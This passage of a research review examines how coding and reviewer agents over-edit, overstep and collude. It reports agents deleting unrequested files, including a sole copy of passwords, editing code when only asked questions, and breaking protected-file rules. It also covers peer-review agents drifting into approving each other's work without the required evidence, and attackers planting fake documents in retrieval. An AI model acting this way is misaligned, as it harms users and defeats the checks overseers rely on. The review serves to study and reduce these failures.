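2. Undo one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
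3. Rerun the tests. If they fail, the patch needs the unit. If they still pass, the unit counts as unneeded.
4. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.

The patch's score is the number of needed units divided by the total number of units. In one of the paper's examples, a function that reads dates crashes on an empty string when it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four units: the fix, an extra type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is missing, so the score is 1/4.

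Removing units one at a time can mislead in two ways. If two checks guard against the same error, the program needs one of them, but each counts as unneeded because the other still catches the error. An unrequested function can count as needed because removing it without the line that calls it crashes the program, even though both could be removed. A pruner that deletes code should therefore keep earlier deletions in place when it reruns the tests after each new one, and should also try removing linked units together.

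### Whether agents' patches are too big

Goel and colleagues graded 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but the ratio was 1.09 outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21% and documentation 13%. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

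Many maintainers expect a test with every fix, so whether an added test is scope creep depends on the project. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the patched code, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

For code alone, the removal test found that an average of 11% of the units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers' patches. However, these figures depend on how much the tests cover. When all patches were pooled, 33% of developers' code units counted as unneeded. Maintainers are unlikely to have merged that much pointless code, so the tests probably didn't cover some behaviour that the developers wanted.

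Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check for units that the tests marked as unneeded. A language model writes short scripts that call the changed code, and the system runs them on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developers' patch. If removing the unit changes the program's behaviour, and the developers' version behaves like the full patch, the unit counts as needed. This check reduced the unneeded share of developers' code from 14% to 3% when averaged per patch, or from 33% to about 5% when all units are pooled.

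The table compares agents with developers on SWE-bench Verified under three definitions of a needed unit, using averages per patch.

| A unit counts as needed if removing it… | Unneeded in agents' patches | Unneeded in developers' patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| makes the tests fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes the tests fail, or loses behaviour that the developers' patch also has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

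The second definition reverses the comparison, but it favours developers. Their patch is the standard, so any unit of theirs that changes behaviour counts as needed. The third definition gives agents the same leniency, and they again over-edit less than developers. It would be useless to a scope pruner, however, because it would count an unrequested feature as needed if the feature changed behaviour. Whether agents over-edit more than developers therefore depends largely on whether the developers' patch defines what the task required.

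Patch size is a poor substitute for any of these checks. Goel and colleagues tried to predict which of the agents' edits fell outside every function the developers had changed. The removal test predicted this moderately well, while edit size did no better than chance.

### Why patches grow

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for reasons why successful agent patches were longer than the developers'. They first removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python. Two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each patch that was still longer than its counterpart, with as many causes as applied:

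| Cause of extra length | Share of longer patches |
| --- | --- |
| Wordy implementation of the same fix | about 60% |
| Scope creep | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | about 10% |

The scope creep figure is probably too high for most purposes. Both judges had instructions to assume that the developers' patch was minimal and optimal, and to count reformatting, changed imports and edits to any function the developers had left alone as scope creep. When Wang and colleagues separately asked the same judges only about differences in what the code does, the judges flagged unrelated changes in a little over 10% of successful patches. The two percentages have different bases, but much of the scope creep was probably cosmetic.

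How much a delete-only pruner can help depends on the mix of causes. It can remove an unrequested feature or a needless guard, but it can't shorten a wordy implementation, because every line of a clumsy loop may be necessary until someone rewrites the loop.

Cleaning up after debugging wouldn't help much either. Goel and colleagues traced each of 3,987 unneeded code units to the step at which the agent wrote it. Only 154 came from exploring or debugging, while agents wrote 83% as part of the fix itself. Stopping an agent when its own tests first passed also made almost no difference, because it had already written most of the unneeded code.

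### What happens when a pruner relies on tests

In normal use, a pruner doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried pruning patches with only what an agent would have. In one version, the model had to justify every block of its own patch and drop what it couldn't justify. In the others, the system deleted any unit whose removal left the available tests passing. The deletions in the table are graded by the stronger check described above. The values of *f*, the share of needed units that the pruner wrongly deleted, are calculated from the published counts.

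| Method | Unneeded units deleted (*s*) | Needed units deleted (*f*) | Deletions that were correct | Patches that still solved the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model audits its own patch | 36% | 4% | 66% | 98% |
| Agent's own tests | 67% | 13% | 40% | 87% |
| Agent's own tests and the project's existing tests | 67% | 10% | 46% | 89% |

The last row almost exactly matches the pruner in the earlier worked example. Only about 12% of the units in these patches were unneeded, so more than half of the deletions were mistakes even though *f* was fairly low. Most of the wrongly deleted code did something that neither set of tests exercised.

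The comparison between methods is rough because test-based pruning covered only the 2,495 patches with a usable test command, while the self-audit covered 6,345. Still, the difference in *f* is large and makes sense, since a model that reads the issue can recognise wanted behaviour that no test covers.

A test that fails without a unit is good evidence that the unit is needed, but passing tests are only weak evidence that it isn't. A pruner should therefore use tests to block deletions and have a separate reason for each deletion, such as the unit's lack of any connection to the request. Goel and colleagues did not test this combination. It would presumably reduce wrong deletions, but it would also miss at least as many unneeded units as the self-audit does.

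### Unrequested actions

Scope creep can do more damage when an agent acts instead of writing, because some actions can't be undone. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 scenarios to measure this. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. The task only requires deleting the junk, so an agent that also deletes the settings file counts as overeager. Three of the four agent products they show deleted it. They judged each run by applying fixed rules to its logs, without using a model as judge.

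Qu and colleagues also ran 76 hand-picked scenarios in two versions, identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The agent product Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, was overeager in none of the scenarios with that paragraph and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. Qu and colleagues treat these effects as upper bounds. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied several other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope probably helps, but it is uncertain how much.

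The choice of product made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap in overeagerness. Asking didn't obviously make the agent less useful. Averaged over models, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged as overeager were not, and these false alarms all came from one type of scenario.

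Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user and supply the results of the agent's commands for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the simulated user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra nevertheless changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When the user asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek built it and then reported that it was feasible.

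A human checked ten of these verdicts and agreed with the judge model on seven. The three disagreements all involved edits to comments or documents, which the checker didn't count. If that sample is representative, only a little over half of the flagged sessions involved changes to working code, but ten sessions are too few to say much. Lim and Neo also tested whether a written project rule would keep agents from changing protected files. Two of the models always obeyed it, while Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

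Ordinary permission systems are a poor defence against this. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers on agent security and observes that permission rules specify which types of action an agent may take, not whether the user wanted a particular action. A coding agent must be able to edit files, so a permission check allows an unrequested edit for much the same reason that a fact check passes an unrequested paragraph.

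### What a scope pruner needs

The pruner should have the original request word for word, because a plan or summary may already contain the unrequested addition. In the astropy case, the approved plan included `read()`, so only the issue itself could have shown that nobody had asked for it. Qiu and Gill gave reviewers and critics the verbatim request on their other two benchmarks, but didn't compare results with and without it. The paired scenarios from Qu and colleagues show that an explicit statement of scope restrains the agent doing the work, but not that it helps a second agent recognise what to delete. In Song's review experiment, described earlier, adding the original instructions did not help a fresh reviewer find planted errors, but those errors had nothing to do with scope.

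The pruner also needs a rule for necessary side changes. A reasonable one would keep an addition only if at least one of these is true:

- The request names it.
- Something that the request names stops working without it.
- A standing rule of the project requires it, such as a new test for every fix.

The pruner removes anything else from the patch, though it can still mention it to the user as a possible follow-up. Under this rule, `read()` would stay if the main agent could show that the new option didn't work properly without it. Goel and colleagues tested only the second condition, using the removal test, and the results above show how many needed units it deletes when test coverage is thin. The pruner also has to apply the first condition in reverse, by checking that everything requested is still there. Otherwise it may repeat the mistake of the coding agents that removed a defect by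 deleting the requested feature.

Finally, the pruner needs the authority to reject suggestions as well as edits. By the time `read()` was in the patch, the main agent had also removed `start_line`, and undoing one change without the other might have left broken code. Rejecting the reviewer's question during planning would have avoided both changes. Qiu and Gill's evidence rule doesn't provide this authority, because it tests whether a reported bug is real, and a real bug can still be outside the task. Their critic would need another verdict for concerns that are valid but out of scope. They suggest a scope-checking critic as future work but did not build one.

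The closest tested substitutes for a scope pruner are instructions and self-audits. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for minimal changes reduced over-editing in single functions but barely helped with whole repositories. Their own self-audit rarely flagged code that was needed, but it missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code and only examined finished patches. Their agents worked without a separate critic, so their results don't measure how much unneeded code a critic adds. Applying the removal test to patches written with and without a critic would measure that directly, and adding a third group with a scope pruner would show how much of it the pruner prevents.

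## Agents told to attack a draft

Red-team pipelines check whether a claim is true, but not whether it falls within what the user asked for. They keep a claim only if an attempt to refute it fails, whereas a critic-reviser pipeline keeps a claim unless the critic objects and the reviser acts on the objection.

Which claims stay in a draft depends on what the attacker has to prove. The bridge inspection report gives no cause for the corrosion, so an attacker that has to disprove the summary's claim that heavy lorries caused it will fail, and the claim will stay. An attacker that only has to show that the report doesn't support the claim will succeed immediately. Trying only to disprove claims catches those that contradict the source but misses those that are merely unsupported, so some agent also has to make the case for each claim.

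### How Refute-or-Promote rejects findings

Abhinav Agarwal developed the system in *Refute-or-Promote* during a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. Each candidate defect goes through four stages:

1. One agent argues that the defect is real and exploitable, and two attackers argue that it isn't. The attackers see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning. The candidate advances only if the first agent makes a plausible case and neither attacker refutes it with evidence from the code.
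2. Two advocates face three attackers. One attacker has a full summary of the earlier work, one has only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, has a partial summary.
3. Agents try to reproduce the defect by running code, and others challenge its severity rating.
4. A model from a different family gets a short summary and makes its own critique.

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates (79%). The first stage rejected about 63% of them, and the second rejected about 42% of the rest. Those two rates alone would leave about 37 candidates, only one more than the roughly 36 that survived all the stages, yet Agarwal credits about five rejections to the fourth stage. The breakdown is approximate because Agarwal assigned rejections to stages afterwards and some campaigns added candidates partway through. On the two targets tested with the final procedure, the agents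 rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

A high rejection rate doesn't show that the attackers are any good, since attackers that rejected everything would reach 100%. The rate also depends on the candidates. About 20 of the 23 candidates in the C++ standard held up, and nearly all of those were editorial mistakes.

Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. The security work led to four CVEs (entries in the public register of vulnerabilities), one still under embargo, and eight other fixes that maintainers merged. Together these are apparently about a third of the security candidates that survived, and some of the others were still under review.

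Agarwal didn't measure recall, so we don't know how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real defects. Agarwal also didn't run the system without its attackers. About 15 agents found two of the CVEs in libfuse, a file-system library, while more than 80 found none in Chrome, so the choice of target may matter more than the procedure.

### When every agent agrees

In the first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that didn't exist. They claimed that the library's responses to altered messages revealed whether each one had decrypted into a valid format, which would help an attacker recover the contents. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed the flaw. A fresh agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, and the two responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical. The reviewers had all assumed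 that any validly formatted message yields the real key, but only the original does. Agarwal made testing compulsory after this failure.

Agents can also be wrong when they unanimously reject something. They dismissed an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search for smaller triggers. It found one of 4.8 KB, and the defect became one of the four CVEs. Agarwal suggests automating this with an agent that defends any candidate the others have unanimously rejected, but hasn't tested the idea.

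Agarwal concludes that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence by itself. The cases don't fully support this, because they are memorable failures and there is no count of how often unanimous verdicts were right. They do show that adding more attackers of the same kind can't replace a test. A different kind of attacker helps somewhat. In the libfuse campaign, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved. For a summary, the closest thing to a test is finding the passage in the source that supports a claim.

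### Auditing answers about withdrawn drugs

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacking agent web search. One language model plays five roles, one of which handles small talk and has no part in the experiment. Of the other four, a router recognises medical questions, a clinical agent chooses a treatment, an extractor picks out the drug and the condition, and an "adversarial safety auditor" searches the web for signs that the drug has been banned or withdrawn. If the auditor flags a drug, the clinical agent has to exclude it and try again, up to three times. If the system finds no safe option, it declines to answer.

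The test has 103 multiple-choice questions. In each, the most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning. The table compares each model answering alone with the same model in the five-agent system.

| Model | Error rate alone | Error rate with auditor | Chose the flagged drug alone | Chose it with auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.0% | 37.9% | 97.1% | 34.0% |
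| Llama-3-8B | 98.1% | 38.8% | 92.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% | 40.8% | 76.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 35.9% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 99.0% | 35.9% | 84.5% | 26.2% |

Osama and colleagues call this a reduction of about 53%, which matches the smallest fall in percentage points. In relative terms, error rates fell by 57% to 64%.

The baseline was easy to beat. Its prompt requires the model to explain why the correct option is correct and to finish by naming a letter, so it cannot decline. The clinical agent is allowed to answer that no safe option exists, and it can also search the web. Some of the improvement may come from each of these differences. A fair baseline would be a single agent with web search and permission to refuse.

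The number of correct answers lost is unknown. Osama and colleagues report that "accuracy" fell and call this a deliberate trade-off, but they define accuracy as the share of answers that chose the flagged drug, so the fall is mostly the same improvement counted twice. The real loss would be refusing to recommend safe drugs, but the test has no questions where a safe drug is the expected answer. The scoring also appears to penalise a safe alternative as if it were a banned drug. Drugs with black box warnings complicate this further, because they are still on sale and sometimes appropriate.

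Even with live search, more than a third of the answers were errors. Some of these errors may have occurred because between 14% and 26% of calls to individual agents produced no usable result. If the error rate approximates the share of bad claims the auditor missed, its catch rate *s* is about 0.6. Its false-alarm rate *f* is unmeasured.

### Testing a claim against its contradiction

An agent that has to attack whatever it is given will sometimes argue for something false. In *CSMAD*, Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving the second agent a different statement to judge instead of a side to take:

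1. A language model writes two contradictions of the claim, one a plain negation and the other in natural wording. For "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", the natural version might say that such chairs wear out fast.
2. A small classifier checks whether the natural version really contradicts the claim. If it doesn't, the system uses the negation.
3. One agent judges whether the claim is true, and another judges the contradiction.
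4. If both agents accept their statements or both reject them, they exchange reasons and judge again, for up to two rounds.
5. A judge weighs the two arguments and rules on the original claim.

A claim and its contradiction can't both be true, so if the agents accept both, at least one agent is wrong. If they reject both, they may be right, because both statements can be false unless one is the plain negation of the other. For example, if the bridge summary reports corrosion in two bearings, the natural contradiction might be "three bearings", and both are false if the real number is four.

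Gupta and colleagues used yes/no questions (BoolQ) and scientific claims (SciFact) to compare the method with other kinds of debate. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoolQ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciFact | Qwen3-8B, BoolQ | Qwen3-8B, SciFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent reflecting | 75.2 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 53.8 |
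| Collaborative debate | 80.5 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial debate | 78.9 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| Preset stances (CFMAD) | 82.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| CSMAD | 84.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.7 |

Adversarial debate did worse than collaborative debate in three of the four columns, with the widest gap for the smaller model on BoolQ, so telling agents to disagree is evidently not enough. CSMAD led CFMAD by only two points with Claude but by more than four with Qwen, and it used 28% fewer tokens. With Claude, on 5,481 claims from product descriptions, 23% of them false, CSMAD raised recall of false claims by 12.7 points and precision by 3.9 over a single agent using reflection. Amazon, where Gupta and colleagues work, didn't allow them to publish the underlying scores, so *s* and *f* can't be calculated.

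The contradiction has to be well written. In a sample of 300, the natural versions were correct 78.0% of the time overall but only 63.2% for precise numbers. The classifier and the fallback raised the overall figure to 95.6%. Plain negations are logically the safest contradictions, but using only them reduced Claude's BoolQ score from 84.3 to 79.2, below collaborative debate. This is probably because "it is not true that" gives an agent nothing new to look for.

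CFMAD, the strongest competing method, comes from *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024). It assigns each agent an answer to defend, in the hope that agents defending false answers will waver first. On one set of true-or-false claims, over half of the opposing agents agreed after one round, although they were told to hold their positions.

### A challenger without the documents

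Systems that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) search for documents and then answer from them, so a bad search can produce a well-sourced wrong answer. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two debates, in a method called Debate-Augmented RAG. In the first, one agent defends the current search queries, a challenger proposes changes, and a judge chooses between them. In the second, a proponent answers from the documents, while a challenger who can't see them starts from its own knowledge. The two exchange answers for three rounds before a judge picks one.

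Hu and colleagues hide the documents from the challenger so that misleading ones can't directly influence it, whereas *MARCH* hides the draft from its Checker. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were exactly correct, on 500 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | With both debates | Both debates, challenger sees the documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
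| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 60.8% | 57.4% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 38.6% | 37.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 28.8% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6% | 69.2% | 68.2% |

The debates helped most on questions that need several facts or steps (the last three rows) and did little for simple ones. Showing the challenger the documents lowered all six scores. A drop in all six is unlikely to be chance, although only the drop on 2WikiMultihopQA clearly exceeds sampling error.

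The published figures also suggest that a challenger that can't see the documents helps when they lack the answer, but can talk the proponent out of a right answer when they contain it. On TriviaQA, the second debate raised right answers from 22 to 51 on the 176 questions whose documents lacked the answer. On the other 324, the totals imply that right answers fell from 264 to 253. Natural Questions shows the same pattern, with a fall from 186 to 177 when the documents contained the answer, while 2WikiMultihopQA improved in both groups.

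A challenge can help even when it is wrong. In one case, the question was whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The proponent misread its documents and answered "Nina", and the challenger wrongly answered "Jackie Burkhart". The proponent then returned to the documents to rebut the challenger and found the right answer, Laurie Forman.

More debate didn't reliably improve accuracy, which on TriviaQA was 62.4% with one round of the second debate and 60.2% with two. The full system made about ten model calls per question on StrategyQA. It is also designed to produce correct answers rather than faithful ones, so it might override a source that a summary is supposed to follow.

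### Attackers that invent faults

An attacker can also report a fault that isn't there. OpenAI ran into this problem early with *CriticGPT*, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then rated critiques of it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally.

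Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a longer list is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system searches over 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *λ* × number of passages criticised

Raising *λ* produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also invent more false ones. The right setting depends on how harmful missed bugs are compared with invented ones, and a pruner's threshold involves a similar tradeoff. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training.

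Adding a person improved the trade-off between finding problems and inventing them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques covered about as much as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They still contained more of these than critiques by contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave only 6% of the "flawless" answers such low ratings. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and a confident critique may sway the reviewer.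 The 24% figure also means that most of the reported problems were unfounded or too minor to matter much.

Later attackers still invent faults, at rates that vary widely. Agarwal's bug-hunting agents had to argue against their own candidates before reporting them, but later stages still rejected 79%. The attackers also lowered the severity rating in 8 of 9 measured cases. *Refute-or-Promote* cites a false-positive rate of about 28% from a search for Linux vulnerabilities with OpenAI's o3. It also cites the software project curl, which closed its bug bounty after AI-generated reports helped push the share of confirmed reports below 5%. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether attackers are improving. But most of these error rates are too high for a pruner to safely delete everything an attacker reports, as was the case with the fresh reviewer in Song's experiment.

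### Demanding a fixed number of flaws

Some prompts make this worse by requiring the critic to find something. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) have a model write a draft, name exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and then revise. The quota is meant to prevent an empty critique. In all ten trials, the judge rated the revision better than the draft.

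That result is weak. GPT-5 wrote, criticised and judged the text, and every trial used the same request for a software project plan. An earlier method, which regenerated the plan until two versions were similar, had won 75 of 100 trials. A method with a true success rate of 75% would win ten out of ten trials about 6% of the time. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may list three problems of style rather than substance, and they didn't test the quota on drafts that were already sound.

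If a critic must report three faults and the draft has only *k* real ones, where *k* is less than three, the critic has to invent or exaggerate at least 3 − *k*. The original bridge draft contains three unsupported claims, so a perfect pruner with a quota of three would delete exactly those. A second run would delete three of the nine supported claims that remained, and after two more runs the page would be empty. If a draft had five false claims, the pruner would have to stop after three and leave two in place.

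Requiring the attacker to check a set number of claims would be safer than requiring it to find a set number of faults. For example, it could name the three weakest claims and quote the source for or against each, with "no fault found" as an acceptable answer. This would still prevent an empty critique, but the number of deletions would depend on the evidence.

### Attackers used in training

An attacker can also work during training. For CriticGPT, human contractors inserted bugs and had to check that a critic missed each one at least once in three tries. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) automates the attacker, which writes misleading fake search results, mixes them with real ones and shuffles the order. The *generator*, here the proposer, has to answer correctly anyway. This teaches the proposer to ignore false evidence, so a pruner has less to delete, although the attacker itself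 removes nothing.

The attacker's reward is the generator's *perplexity* on the right answer when it sees only the fake document:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token in the right answer)

A higher value means that the fake made the right answer seem less likely. For each question, the attacker learns to prefer the fake with the highest perplexity over the one with the lowest. The generator then trains to minimise

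−log *P*(right answer, given the attacked documents) + *α* × *D*

where *D* measures how much the fakes change its predictions and *α* is normally 0.2. The agents repeat this for several rounds, with opposed but not strictly zero-sum rewards.

The generator was Llama 2 7B. In the tests, five of the ten documents were fakes written by a model other than the attacker. The scores are the percentage of responses that contained the right answer.

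| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | PopQA (not used in training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.2 | 56.5 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.7 | 66.6 | 46.8 | 42.5 |
| One adversarial round | 53.1 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| Two rounds | 57.7 | 69.3 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| Three rounds | 56.1 | 67.9 | 48.5 | 48.9 |

On the three datasets used in training, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for between two thirds and four fifths of the best improvement. The adversarial rounds contributed more on PopQA, but those scores vary too much to show how many rounds are best. Fakes written by a stronger model also did more damage. When Llama 3 70B wrote them, the generator scored 49.2 on Natural Questions after three rounds.

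Removing the fake documents from the first round of training lowered the F1 score on Natural Questions from 58.9 to 54.4, so training on them helps. But a fixed attacker that produced equally varied fakes might work as well, so these results don't show that the attacker has to learn. Comparing a fixed attacker with one that learns would isolate the effect of opposition.

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) adopts the method from *ATM* to make the answering model in a search system more robust to irrelevant and misleading documents. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) argues that such elaborate training helps less as models become more powerful. This is a serious concern for *ATM*, because its generator was a small 2023 model with much to gain from any fine-tuning.

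## How pairs drift into approving each other's work

Even without any training, an agent that remembers which of its earlier decisions went well may come to accept work that it would have rejected at the start. This gradual change in standards is *drift*. It can end in *collusion*, where both agents approve work without the evidence that the rules require, whether or not either intends to deceive. Collusion takes several rounds to develop, whereas the false consensus in Qiu and Gill's code reviews formed within a single argument.

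### The peer-verification game

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game to study this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), who reran the game and rescored its published runs in *PROVE*, describe how it works. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has five steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The system logs every tool call the agent makes.
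2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete, unaltered log.
4. The agents learn whether each verdict matched the truth. Every verdict that did earns both of them 10 points.
5. Each agent writes a private note about the episode, which stays in its memory.

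The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages hold about 1,000 characters in total. The full log therefore never arrives, and the rule allows only rejection. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway.

Across ten models, 93.6% of runs included unsupported mutual acceptance. Luo and colleagues give separate figures for each model on ten of the task sequences:

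| Model | Collusive episodes | Runs with at least one | Tasks solved correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
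| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

Each row covers only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but Gemma 4 clearly colluded less than most of the other models. Being good at the tasks did not prevent collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still colluded in 82% of episodes, which means its agents typically began accepting each other's work in the second or third episode.

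Shi, Zhang and Yang also found that agents colluded less when they could see less of their history. Luo and colleagues report this result but not how large the effect was, and they object that agents need their memory to be useful on long jobs.

### From rejection to acceptance

One of Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B shows how an agent can stop following the rule. In the second episode, the agent rejected its partner's work because the log was missing. The work was correct, so the feedback marked the rejection as wrong. The agent then wrote in its private note that it would accept answers that matched its own findings "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit". In the third episode, it noted that the log had not arrived, recalled that "rejecting without complete evidence was marked wrong", and accepted the work.

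Most agents in these runs followed the same sequence. Of the rejections made without a log, 91% drew feedback that the verdict was wrong. After such feedback, agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and after writing one, they accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time. Agents that had not written a note switched to accepting only 9% of the time. Once an agent had earned points for an unsupported acceptance, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. More than half of the agents had accepted without a log by the third episode, and all of them had by the sixth.

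The notes may not cause the change, since an agent could write down a decision it was going to make anyway. Luo and colleagues also identified the notes by keyword, which is a rough method. But the published runs show the same link when a model classifies the notes. Claude Opus 4.6 agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting the next time in 97.2% of cases after a note that relaxed the rule, and never after a note that didn't.

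A pruner could face the same pressure. Suppose it deletes the claim that heavy lorries corroded the bridge's bearings, because the inspection report gives no cause, and an engineer later confirms the claim. The deletion was right given the report, but feedback based on whether the claim was true would count it as a mistake. After a few such corrections, the pruner might start to keep any claim that sounds plausible.

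### Most of the accepted work was correct

Accepting may seem sensible in this game. The agents in Luo and colleagues' runs solved 87% of their tasks correctly, but no agent could send the log, so a reviewer that insisted on the rule would have rejected a lot of sound work. Accepting also earned more points on average.

But the reviewers didn't distinguish sound work from faulty work. The published percentages for the ten runs imply these counts:

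| Partner's work | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 124 | 50 | 174 |
| Faulty | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The agents accepted 81% of the faulty work and 71% of the correct work. A pruner that reviewed this way would have a catch rate *s* of 0.19 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.29, and would raise the error rate slightly, from 13% to 14.5%. With only 26 faulty items, its decisions are statistically indistinguishable from rejecting at random. The review contributed nothing, and most of the accepted work was correct because the agents were good at their own tasks.

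The impossible rule isn't the whole explanation, either. In another version of the game, the messages could carry the full log. Agents accepted about 92% of the time when the complete log arrived and about 95% when it didn't. Some logs in the second group had arrived with altered formatting, but that group's figure is still about 95% under a looser check that ignores punctuation and spacing. Reviewers in this version caught 8 of 26 faulty items.

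### Removing the reward or the partner

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what keeps the habit going once it has formed. Pairs of agents played a shorter version of the game, with two message rounds per episode, until both had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved their memories and resumed play from that point under different conditions, using 15 saved pairs for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

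| Change after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unsupported acceptance costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
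| The reward stops and both lose their past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| The reward stops and both lose all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was needed to start the collusion, since pairs that never received one never colluded, but the collusion continued after the reward stopped. This happened both in pairs that had openly agreed to it in the chat and in pairs where one agent had privately relaxed the rule. A DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It had apparently come to regard accepting a summary as the protocol.

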